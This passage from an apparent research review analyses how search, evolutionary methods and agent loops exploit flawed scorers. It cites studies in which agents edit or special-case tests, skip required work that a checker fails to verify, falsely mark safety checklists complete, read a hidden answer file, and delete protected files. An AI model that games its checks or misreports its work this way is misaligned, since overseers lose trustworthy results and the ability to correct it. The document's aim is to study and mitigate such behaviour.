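Newer systems use different kinds of simulator. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent drafts a series of calls to software tools, receives simulated replies and revises the draft before running the chosen plan. In *TESS* (2026), which is designed for household robots, a language model writes a short Python function for each type of action, since opening a fridge and opening a cabinet have similar effects. Running this code is faster than calling a model for every prediction, and people can inspect the code, but a mistake in one function will affect every plan that uses that type of action.

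Predicted outcomes help selection only if they are accurate about the things that matter to the choice. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that agents choose much better when they have the true outcome of each action, while noisy predictions can leave them worse off than planning without any. A simulator's error on the variables relevant to the decision predicted the quality of the plans much better than its total error, which was a poor predictor.

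Prediction is even harder when the outcome also depends on other people's decisions. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players give secret orders at the same time. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters predicted the entire next board correctly 65% of the time when it had everyone's orders, but only 21% when it had one player's. Larger models and longer game histories helped little, and the models overestimated how often plans would succeed. That bias is a particular problem for search, which will tend to pick the plans whose chances the model overrates most.

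### Programs as the thing that evolves

Evolutionary search also builds on earlier high-scoring candidates, but it edits complete candidates instead of extending partial ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs. A language model receives some of the better ones and writes altered versions, called mutations. A fixed piece of code, the evaluator, runs and scores each new program, and the high-scoring programs are used to produce the next generation.

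Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of which involve finding a mathematical object that maximises or minimises some quantity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several. One problem is to find the smallest set of points, in a certain finite space, that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found slightly smaller sets than the best known ones in three, four and five dimensions. Other AI systems then helped prove that the constructions work, and in one case produced a proof that Lean verified.

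In these experiments, AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for the object, rather than programs that write it down directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single call to the language model could start a search through millions of candidates, so counting model calls greatly underestimates how much optimisation took place.

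Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier is critical and report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some verifiers could be exploited because they checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the verifier tests it only on a grid, a program can score well with a function that dips below zero between the grid points. Evaluators that relied on cheap language models were also vulnerable. Scores that gave credit for near misses sometimes worked better than all-or-nothing scores, because they showed which failures were closer to success.

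In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that writes programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. It reported that many of these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions, but outside users who tested them could not reproduce some of the speedups. Sakana wrote that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let a program avoid the check for correct results. The company also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, tightened the evaluation and said it would revise its paper.

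When the check is exact, evolutionary search has no flaw in the check to exploit. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, such that no three rows and three columns cross only at ones. Software can test every combination, so any grid that passes is a valid example. Using an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with commercial Gemini and Claude models, they found the exact maximum for three grid sizes where it was unknown and gave lower bounds for 41 more, at $15 to $30 per case. But on seven grid sizes where the maximum was already known, the search reached it only four times.

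*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the evaluator's check is incomplete. In one task, programs had to order 100 database transactions so that they finished quickly. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. One evolutionary method produced a program that scored about four times the previous best by scheduling one transaction and skipping the other 99.

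Only 2 of that method's 40 runs found this trick. A researcher who ran the method once would have had a 5% chance of getting it, compared with 44% for one who ran it ten times and kept the best result. Evolution can then spread an exploit within a run. When the team later audited the task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs in the worst run all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that exploit produced.

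An exploit spreads easily if altered copies still work. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested this with small, deliberately faulty checkers. Depending on the task, 51% to 89% of the test outputs initially passed the faulty checker but failed a stricter one. After one round of keeping those outputs and altering them, this rose to 100% for maths answers, tool calls and code. Ray's loop used the stricter checker to select exploits, so they would probably spread more slowly in an ordinary search.

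### Search and plain sampling at the same cost

Papers on evolutionary search usually compare it with independent sampling by letting each method generate the same number of programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) found that this gives evolutionary search about six times as much compute. An evolutionary proposal uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt includes the program to edit and some of its predecessors, while an independent attempt uses 4,000 to 6,000.

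One study compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, using GPT-5-mini, equal numbers of tokens and an audit to remove exploits. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher. One apparent fivefold advantage in transaction scheduling shrank to 2% once programs had to schedule every transaction. In the other three comparisons, evolution's best score was 23% to 28% higher. All three involved the same geometry problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

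The geometry problem seems to suit building on earlier results because a good arrangement can be improved repeatedly. On the other four tasks, a fresh attempt did almost as well as an edit of the current best program. Longer runs might widen evolution's advantage over sampling, since evolution was still improving at the largest budget compared, while sampling had nearly stopped. The advantage also depends on the model. On a task about planning data transfers, it was 5% or less with GPT-5-mini but 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

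Koh and colleagues compared their tree search for web agents with running the agent several times and keeping the run that GPT-4o scored highest. A search limited to five pages per decision used about as much compute as five complete runs. It succeeded on 32% of the 200 tasks, while choosing among complete runs levelled off at about 30% as more runs were added. Expanding the search to up to 20 pages per decision raised success to 37% but used much more compute.

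The agent in *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) has since done better than that search on the image-based web tasks, with no more than a third of the tokens. Both use GPT-4o, but the newer agent draws on experience from earlier tasks instead of exploring a tree of pages.

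## How can an agent loop find loopholes that single answers do not?

Best-of-n and tree search both need a program that compares candidates. An agent loop usually follows a single line of work, but selection still happens because the model tries something else when an attempt fails and stops when one succeeds. Each attempt also starts from a record of the earlier ones, so the attempts are not independent draws and the n-fold limit doesn't apply.

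### From goal to stopping rule

*ReAct* (2022) introduced the pattern that many agent loops still follow. The software gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes a "thought", which has no effect outside the text, and then an action, such as a search query. The software carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the prompt. The model then writes its next thought. As *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes it, the cycle ends when the model writes a "finish" action containing its answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

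*Reflexion* (2023) added an outer loop. An actor attempts the whole task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, another model call produces a short note on what went wrong. The software stores the note and includes it in the actor's prompt for the next attempt. The loop repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt. AutoGPT, an open-source program that became popular in 2023, gave the model more control. The user typed in a goal, and GPT-4 divided it into subtasks and worked through them with little further input.

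Current coding agents use much the same loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that Codex keeps calling tools until the model writes a message to the user instead. That message may only report that the work is finished, since the main output is often the code the agent has changed on the user's computer.

In these designs the model can decide when to stop, so developers usually add a fixed limit on turns, retries, time or spending. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one such loop, the program kept calling the model as long as the model kept requesting web searches, and every search made the prompt longer.

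### Retrying until the check passes

Suppose a wholesaler tells an agent to get the weekly fuel bill below a target. The agent tries plans one at a time in a simulator and stops at the first one that meets the target. It doesn't rank the plans, but it still selects by outcome, because it returns only plans that have met the target.

Let h be the chance that a fresh attempt passes honestly, and g the chance that it passes through a loophole, such as leaving out the distant customers. As with false positives from a weak test, the accepted plan uses the loophole with probability

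g / (g + h)

The table uses an invented g of 0.1% and treats each attempt as an independent draw.

| Target | Honest pass rate per attempt | Accepted plans that use the loophole | Runs that end in the loophole, with at most 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 1% | 9% | 6% |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 50% | 9% |
| Impossible | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The model and the simulator are the same in every row, but as the target gets harder, fewer honest plans meet it and end the loop before the agent finds the loophole. If the target is impossible to meet honestly, the run ends only when the agent finds the loophole or reaches the limit on attempts.

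*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made programming tasks impossible by altering their tests to contradict the written specification. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and to stop if they found faulty tests, so any program that passed had cheated. On real software issues with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or that counted its own calls so it could return different answers to the same input.

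Zhong and colleagues also let agents submit up to ten times, telling them after each failure which tests they had failed. Compared with allowing one submission, this raised the models' average rate of cheating on the contradictory tests from 33% to 38%, and their average success on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. Even agents with one submission could run commands and read their output for many turns beforehand, so the comparison shows what extra feedback adds to an existing loop, but not how often the models would have cheated without one.

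Letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a person made a much larger difference for some models. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This is what we would expect from the formula, because reporting the fault gives the loop another way to end.

Harder tasks may increase cheating by making honest wins rarer, or reduce it by making cheats harder to find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text versions of the word game Wordle and two other puzzles. Most of their five models used the loopholes more often as the puzzles got harder and honest wins became rarer. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. These tasks had no honest solution at any level of difficulty, so h was always zero and difficulty could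 only affect how easily an agent found a way to cheat. The researchers suggest that even cheating may require an agent to understand a complicated program first.

### Feedback that changes the next attempt

In a loop, the result of one attempt becomes part of the prompt for the next. Alexander Pan and colleagues studied this in a 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking means that a system gets better at its stated objective over repeated rounds while causing more harm, even though the model's parameters don't change.

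An agent loop can find loopholes through two mechanisms. In output refinement, the model revises its text in response to feedback. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a GPT-4 agent rewriting tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic. In policy refinement, the model changes its strategy after seeing what its actions did. For instance, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. Scoring only the final state makes such behaviour more likely because, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, it leaves the steps in between unconstrained.

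Wan and colleagues reran both kinds of experiment on four models. For output refinement, they measured how often toxicity tended to rise over successive versions of a tweet. For policy refinement, agents used simulated tools, and GPT-4 judged whether the agents had acted unsafely.

| Model | Runs in which tweets became more toxic | Runs with unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
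| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 69% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 85% | 33% |

If toxicity only varied at random, it would rise in about half of the runs, so GPT-3.5's 55% is weak evidence by itself, although the average trend was statistically significant for all four models. The results show that rewriting tweets for engagement can increase toxicity, but a language model judged how engaging each tweet was, and real readers might have reacted differently.

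The figures for unsafe actions are weaker evidence about the loop, because an agent can act unsafely on its first move. A better test varied how many times a tool could return an error during a run, since errors give the agent more reason to look for another route. With GPT-3.5, unsafe runs rose from 10% with no errors to 32% with up to two, then fell to 8% with up to three. Wan and colleagues suspect that frequent errors made the agent give up. GPT-4 showed no such rise, and often stopped when it couldn't finish the task safely. These results only weakly support the idea that obstacles push agents towards harmful strategies.

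In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a different team (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repeated revision improves a text. They used 23 college application essays written by people. A model acting as judge scored each essay and wrote advice, and the same model acting as author revised it, five times in total. Human annotators with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same rubric, without seeing the conversation.

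With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the final round. Only spelling, grammar and punctuation kept improving in both sets of scores. For depth, detail and style, human scores stalled after one revision or got worse in later ones. The program passed each revision on to the next round, so picking the highest-scoring draft can't have caused the growing gap.

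The inflated scores seem to have depended on the earlier conversation. A second copy of the judge, which read each essay without the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was also no longer statistically significant when judge and author saw different numbers of earlier rounds. This held even when the judge saw more rounds than the author, which makes it less likely that the judge simply raised its scores after seeing the author follow its advice. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but human annotators found that its essays improved again in later rounds.

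Feedback from real tests can mislead a model too. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models several turns to revise their programs when some of the tests were wrong. The models couldn't edit the tests, so a model with a correct program should have kept it despite the reported failures. Even recent models often changed their code to satisfy the wrong tests.

### Learning to fake a checklist

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison between single answers and a loop. It uses five tasks, adapted from work by Carson Denison and colleagues, in which a model can score well by behaving badly. In the simplest, the model can agree with a user's philosophical views, and in the next it can overrate the user's poor poems. Two tasks involve a checklist, and in the last the model can rewrite the code that calculates its reward.

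In the checklist tasks, a user is about to rely on an expensive training run and asks the model whether the team completed every check beforehand. The model can read files and run simple commands. It finds that some checks assigned to it are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. The model must then record whether the checks are complete. Recording "true" earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −1.

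McKee-Reid and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 10,240 separate attempts at the harder-to-game version of this task, and it never falsely recorded the checks as complete. They then ran the same model in a loop. After a low score, the software showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The next attempt began with all earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt, and the run ended as soon as an attempt scored highly enough. GPT-4o-mini gamed the task in 2% of 512 such runs.

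More attempts alone can't explain the increase. Zero cases in 10,240 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%. At that rate, a run of ten independent attempts would game the task at most 0.3% of the time, and it would take about 70 attempts per run to reach 2%. Runs in the paper's related experiments had only five or ten. The model's chance of gaming the task must have risen as the record of low-scoring attempts and reflections grew.

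The increase was much larger for more capable models. GPT-4o gamed the task in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in about 1%. With the loop, rates for models other than GPT-4o-mini reached up to 97%, and the more capable ones generally needed fewer rounds. The figures for o1-mini and o1-preview are rough because each comes from only 32 runs. Testing GPT-4o only on single answers would still have been badly misleading about its behaviour in this loop.

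In the experiment, an honest report on the checklist always scored −1, so the reward favoured a false one. The instructions said that the highest scores would go to helpful, correct answers, so the −1 was some evidence that an honest answer was wrong. In some runs, models tried to complete the missing checks instead of planning to deceive. McKee-Reid and colleagues print an abridged transcript in which a model plans to lie about the checklist, but that model was a GPT-4o-mini they had already fine-tuned on successful gaming of two easier tasks.

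Reflection never led a model to tamper with its reward. To succeed at that task, the model had to edit the reward code to return a positive value, and a separate test checked for such edits. Tampering appeared only after the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on successful outputs from its loops, and even then it was very rare. A few rounds of reflection may be enough to find a false entry in a file, but not a plan that needs several unusual steps.

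OpenAI had trained all four models beyond plain prediction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and had used reinforcement learning to teach the o1 models to reason before answering. That training may explain some of the behaviour that appeared in the loop, including the tendency to treat a score as something to improve. The experiment shows that a loop can reveal behaviour in a tuned model that single attempts miss, but it does not show how often a purely predictive model would do the same.

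### A loophole that search did not find

Some loops miss even simple loopholes. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices. It might claim, for example, that a certain column of data is important. A verifier tests each claim by reversing that choice, retraining the system and measuring how much accuracy falls. In simplified form, the score for k claims is

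score = (1/k) × the sum of the falls in accuracy

where a claim adds nothing if accuracy stays the same or rises. The agent can exploit the average by making fewer claims. Suppose it makes eight, and two of them cause accuracy to fall by 4 percentage points each. The score is 8/8, or 1 point. If the agent drops the six claims that make no difference, the score rises to 4 points, even though the system it designed is exactly the same.

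The software optimised accuracy plus a weight times this score. In the original settings the verifier had almost no influence, so finding no gaming there would have meant little. Lee and colleagues then raised the weight in steps to 20, on six datasets with three runs at each setting. At a weight of 20, the verifier in 72% of runs changed which design the software selected, but the number of claims did not clearly fall on any dataset.

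They also checked whether the agent could shorten its lists. When they explained the averaging rule in a prompt and told the agent to make fewer claims, the number of claims fell by 18% to 35% on four of the datasets and barely changed on the other two. The agent could therefore use the loophole on at least four datasets, but search hadn't led it to do so.

Lee and colleagues attribute this null result largely to the design of the loop, which made the loophole hard to discover. The feedback included the accuracy and the verifier's score but not the number of claims, so the agent had no direct sign that shorter lists scored better. Most runs also had only 16 to 19 rounds, and the longest had 38. The working version of the verifier tested some claims together, so deleting a claim didn't always raise the score. A longer run that reported the number of claims might well have ended differently.

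The checklist loop gave its model much clearer feedback than Lee's agent received. The model made one decision that determined its reward, saw the result, and then had to write about how to improve. Lee's agent made around ten or more claims per design on most datasets, and its score also depended on everything else in the design. This suggests that a loop finds a loophole quickly when the feedback makes it obvious which choice caused the low score, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

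Lee and colleagues saw signs of gaming when the agent could test the importance of features before committing to a design. With these tests, the agent made fewer claims on four of the six datasets, and a larger share of them passed. On the Madelon dataset, the average number of claims fell from 25.6 to 14.8. Most of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance. On three datasets, the explanations did at least 50% worse on data the agent hadn't used, though quirks in the scoring may explain part of the drop.

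### What memory adds to extra attempts

Memory also helps agents with honest work. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) compared several methods on ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out simple science experiments. The table shows the average best score out of 100.

| Method | Best score |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 69 |
| Reflexion | 74 |
| Best-of-n | 75 |
| Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own work | 83 |
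| Past attempts and their rewards kept in the prompt | 88 |

Keeping earlier attempts and their rewards worked considerably better than making independent attempts. But Reflexion's notes on failures did no better than best-of-n, so storing lessons isn't always enough.

Among tests on 2026 models, an experiment by Roth and colleagues is the closest parallel to the checklist experiment. They had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the full history kept in the prompt. A file elsewhere on the system contained the answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series. They often needed several games to find the file, but a model that had used the file once almost always used it again. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened the file in this set-up.

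The rules did not forbid reading other files, so a model may have first looked out of curiosity, but repeated use is harder to explain that way. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that learning from rewards in a prompt is closer to imitating examples than to reinforcement learning. Repeated use also fits this argument, because an agent with a winning game in its history can copy it. Imitation explains less of the checklist result. Those runs ended at the first success, so every earlier attempt in the prompt had failed and the model had no successful example to copy.

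How long such a discovery lasts depends partly on how much earlier text the software keeps. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini's output back to it for 30 steps and inserted new text during the run. When the software kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens caused a lasting shift away from the earlier pattern in about 36% of runs. When it kept the full history, 400 tokens caused a lasting shift in about 50% of runs, and 1,500 tokens did so in 75–80%. These loops had no goal or reward, so they show only that a longer memory can make a change in behaviour last.

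The checklist results far exceeded the n-fold limit within a few rounds, so capping the number of attempts is a weaker safeguard for a loop that keeps a record of its failures than for independent draws. Developers need to test the model inside the loop they plan to use, with the same memory, feedback and stopping rule.

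## Which limits on selection reduce the exploitation of scoring errors?

Even with best-of-n sampling, where a cap on the number of attempts is most useful, the developer has to choose the cap. If true quality rises and then falls as the number of attempts grows, a low cap misses some of the improvement, while a high one leads to outputs being selected because the scorer overrates them.

### Stopping at a small n

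Suppose the wholesaler's simulator ranks plans correctly except for the top 1%, which all leave out the distant customers and are worthless. Let the value of every other plan equal its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 0.99. The plan that best-of-n returns then has an average value of

n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1)

When the top 1% of plans are worthless, the expected value of the chosen plan is 0.49 with a single draw, peaks at 0.81 with 9 or 10 draws and falls to 0.36 with 100. If only the top 0.01% were worthless, the peak would come at about 100 draws, so a simulator with a hundredth as many bad plans at the top justifies only ten times as many draws.

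Khalaf and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into a tuning method called HedgeTune. The developer first collects a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true-quality scores, the latter perhaps from a judge too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles, uses the best-of-n formula to estimate average true quality at each n, and finds the n where the estimate stops rising. In tests, this avoided the decline in quality that appeared with some small reward models.

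The method relies on true quality having a single peak, but the delivery plans example showed that it doesn't always have one. The calibration sample also has to contain the scorer's important mistakes, and a sample of 1,000 plans would probably miss a loophole that appears in 1 of every 10,000. With a small n, selection will also usually miss rare good outputs, such as a correct proof that the model writes once in a thousand attempts.

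### Soft best-of-n

Software can also draw a large batch and choose from it less greedily. Soft best-of-n picks output i, with score sᵢ, with probability

exp(λ × sᵢ) / (the sum of exp(λ × sⱼ) over all n outputs)

When λ is 0, the rule chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three plans score 1, 2 and 5, the rule with λ at 0.5 selects them 10%, 16% and 74% of the time.

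With raw scores, soft best-of-n gives little protection against a loophole that scores 20 standard deviations above the mean, because the exponential gives it an enormous weight. HedgeTune uses percentiles, so no score can exceed 1. With a λ of 5 and a very large batch, the top-ranked output is only about five times as likely to be returned as in a single draw. Soft best-of-10,000 would therefore return a loophole that occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs about 0.05% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary best-of-10,000.

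But the average selected plan would be at only the 81st percentile, and best-of-4 reaches the 80th. Measured by percentile, softening the selection from a large batch is nearly the same as picking the best of a small one. Khalaf and colleagues use this near-equivalence in a method called Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random number of draws. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average percentile.

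Softening selection is more useful when the batch size is already fixed. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy rank the top 5% of 60,000 answers in the wrong order. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n, but they needed the true scores to find that λ. Softer selection also gave modest gains in the robot study, though the best setting depended on the kind of simulator error.

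### Discounting uncertain scores

The pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues uses one setting for the number of draws and another, β, for the strength of selection. It gives each output the weight

max(0, (score − cut-off) / β)

and sets the cut-off so that the average weight of the model's ordinary outputs is 1. The software then goes through a series of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

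If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the cut-off is 0.8. An output that scores 0.9 is five times as likely to be selected as it is to appear in a single draw, and one that scores 1 is ten times as likely. The software accepts one draw in ten on average, so it almost always finishes within 100 draws. A larger computing budget doesn't strengthen the selection. The software still returns the 1-in-10,000 loophole at most about 0.1% of the time, and the average selected output stays at the 93rd percentile.

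The rule is pessimistic because it limits how heavily the system relies on outputs that the model rarely produces, where a few large scoring errors could do the most damage. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the best β, the rule's shortfall from the ideal is at most √C × ε, up to a constant, where C measures coverage and ε is the scorer's typical error. In the earlier example, with C about 1 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.001, compared with 0.01 for best-of-n at its best n. The right β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

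Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule with a budget of 8,192 draws. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, OASST, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With stronger reward models, the differences between the two methods on these right-or-wrong questions were mostly within the margin of error, even though the pessimistic rule used the best β the researchers found.

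Yu and colleagues consider this rule too conservative because it treats all rare outputs alike. Their alternative, called caution, lowers the scores of answers that produce unusual internal activity in the reward model. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict some of this activity. The network's prediction error tends to be larger for unusual answers, so caution subtracts a multiple of the error from each answer's score and selects the answer with the highest result.

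The table shows accuracy after selecting from 512 answers by a small Llama model, again with OASST as the reward model.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tasks, although Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K answers. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. This is strong evidence that OASST's top scores were misleading on those two tasks, which also makes the tasks a poor guide to how much the penalty would add to a good reward model.

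The method assumes that unfamiliar answers are more likely to be overrated. This may be true of a confused maths solution, but the penalty could also remove a good delivery plan because it is new. Nor does the penalty fully prevent the decline, since accuracy on GSM8K had already fallen from its peak of 82.6% by 512 draws.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, called quantilization, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by their probability, or a language model's own distribution of outputs.

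Random choice within the top fraction makes each output at most 1/q times as likely as in the base. If harm(y) is the harm that output y would do, then

expected harm = sum of Q(y) × harm(y) ≤ sum of (p(y)/q) × harm(y) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base

where Q(y) is the quantilizer's probability for y and p(y) is the base's. The bound needs harm to be zero or positive for every output, but it doesn't require anyone to know which outputs are harmful. With q = 0.01, if ordinary plans cause an average of £2 of harm that the simulator misses, the quantilizer's plans cause at most £200 on average.

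Best-of-100 has the same guarantee, because of the n-fold limit, but it distributes its choices differently.

| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in an output's probability | 100 times | 100 times |
| Average percentile of the selected output | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Chance that the output is outside the top 1% | 37% | 0% |
| KL divergence | 3.62 nats | 4.61 nats |
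| Chance of returning the 1-in-10,000 loophole | 1% | 1% |

The quantilizer gets better scores for the same limit on harm. *When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other rule can get a higher average score without making some output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, the result matters most when people can specify a safe base distribution but know nothing about the possible harm except that it isn't negative.

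Against a loophole that the scorer ranks first, the quantilizer is safer than best-of-n only when the batch grows. Choosing at random from the best 100 of 10,000 plans still returns the loophole only 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-10,000. The threshold rule from the comparison with best-of-n is also a quantilizer, since it keeps drawing until an output scores in the top fraction.

The limit also applies to good outputs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a model of ordinary human text is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If a model produces a correct solution once in a million draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns it at most once in 10,000 runs. If a sound proof checker can verify solutions, people would do better to keep sampling until one passes.

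Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a flawed score. In one task, a robot meant to hop forward scored points for leaning forward, so a system trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Carey built quantilizers by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01.

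The quantilizers had higher true quality than the score-maximising systems on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than imitating all the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. The imitating networks only approximated the distribution that the theory assumes, which could explain the gap. These tests involved no language models and no search beyond the demonstrations.

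### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The bound is a multiple of the base's expected harm, so it is useless if the base is already dangerous. If earlier training against a similar simulator has led 1% of a model's plans to abandon customers, a hundredfold limit allows every selected plan to abandon them.

A language model that imitates safe people may also be an unsafe base. Suppose the wholesaler's dispatcher would never abandon a customer, but a model trained on the dispatcher's plans gives that option a probability of one in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise this to one in ten, because the guarantee limits the increase relative to the model's probability, not the dispatcher's.

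Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study this problem for systems trained with a KL penalty, which they describe as closely related to quantilization. On the first day a flood cuts off the wholesaler's depot, a careful predictor has no data on what the dispatcher does in this situation, so it should leave some probability on many strategies, especially simple ones. Maximising a flawed score is a simple strategy, and Cohen and colleagues prove that an idealised predictor gives it enough probability for an optimiser to adopt it with only a small KL divergence from the predictor. More training data makes simple new situations rarer, but extremely slowly.

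They also used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a system, penalising it for departing from the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. The base model tends not to rule out simple behaviour, and the system exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose imitating people with a predictor that requests help when its predictions are uncertain. In theory this would solve the problem, but there is no practical version to test yet.

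Repeated choices are the other main weakness. If an agent quantilizes each of two decisions separately with q = 0.01, a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely. After 20 decisions the factor can reach 10⁴⁰, because the factors multiply as they do in step-by-step selection in a tree. Applying the quantilizer once to complete plans keeps the hundredfold limit, but the plan can't respond to anything unexpected. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that the costs are independent. A loophole made of six edits that are harmful only in combination would break that assumption.

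### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also leave the selection rule alone and improve the scorer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the larger-reward-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with groups of five proxies. The proxies in a group learned from the same comparisons but started from different random settings. The team compared three ways to combine their scores, which were to take the average, to take the lowest, or to subtract a penalty for disagreement:

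combined score = average − λ × variance

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, and all give another answer 4.5. Averaging selects the first answer, 5 to 4.5, because of a single high score. Taking the lowest score selects the second, 4.5 to 4. Subtracting λ times the variance from the average also selects the second, because with λ = 0.5 the first answer's combined score drops to 3 while the second's stays at 4.5.

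Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, equivalent to about 8.4 nats. They saw no decline in true quality when they selected answers by the ensemble's lowest score or with the disagreement penalty, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Selecting by the average score did reduce true quality with these noisy labels. With the main set of proxies, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones.

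This is one of the stronger tests of any remedy in this section, although the largest proxy had only 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for scoring, and taking the lowest score can reject a good answer that one member underrates. An ensemble also can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

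### Repairing outcome verifiers

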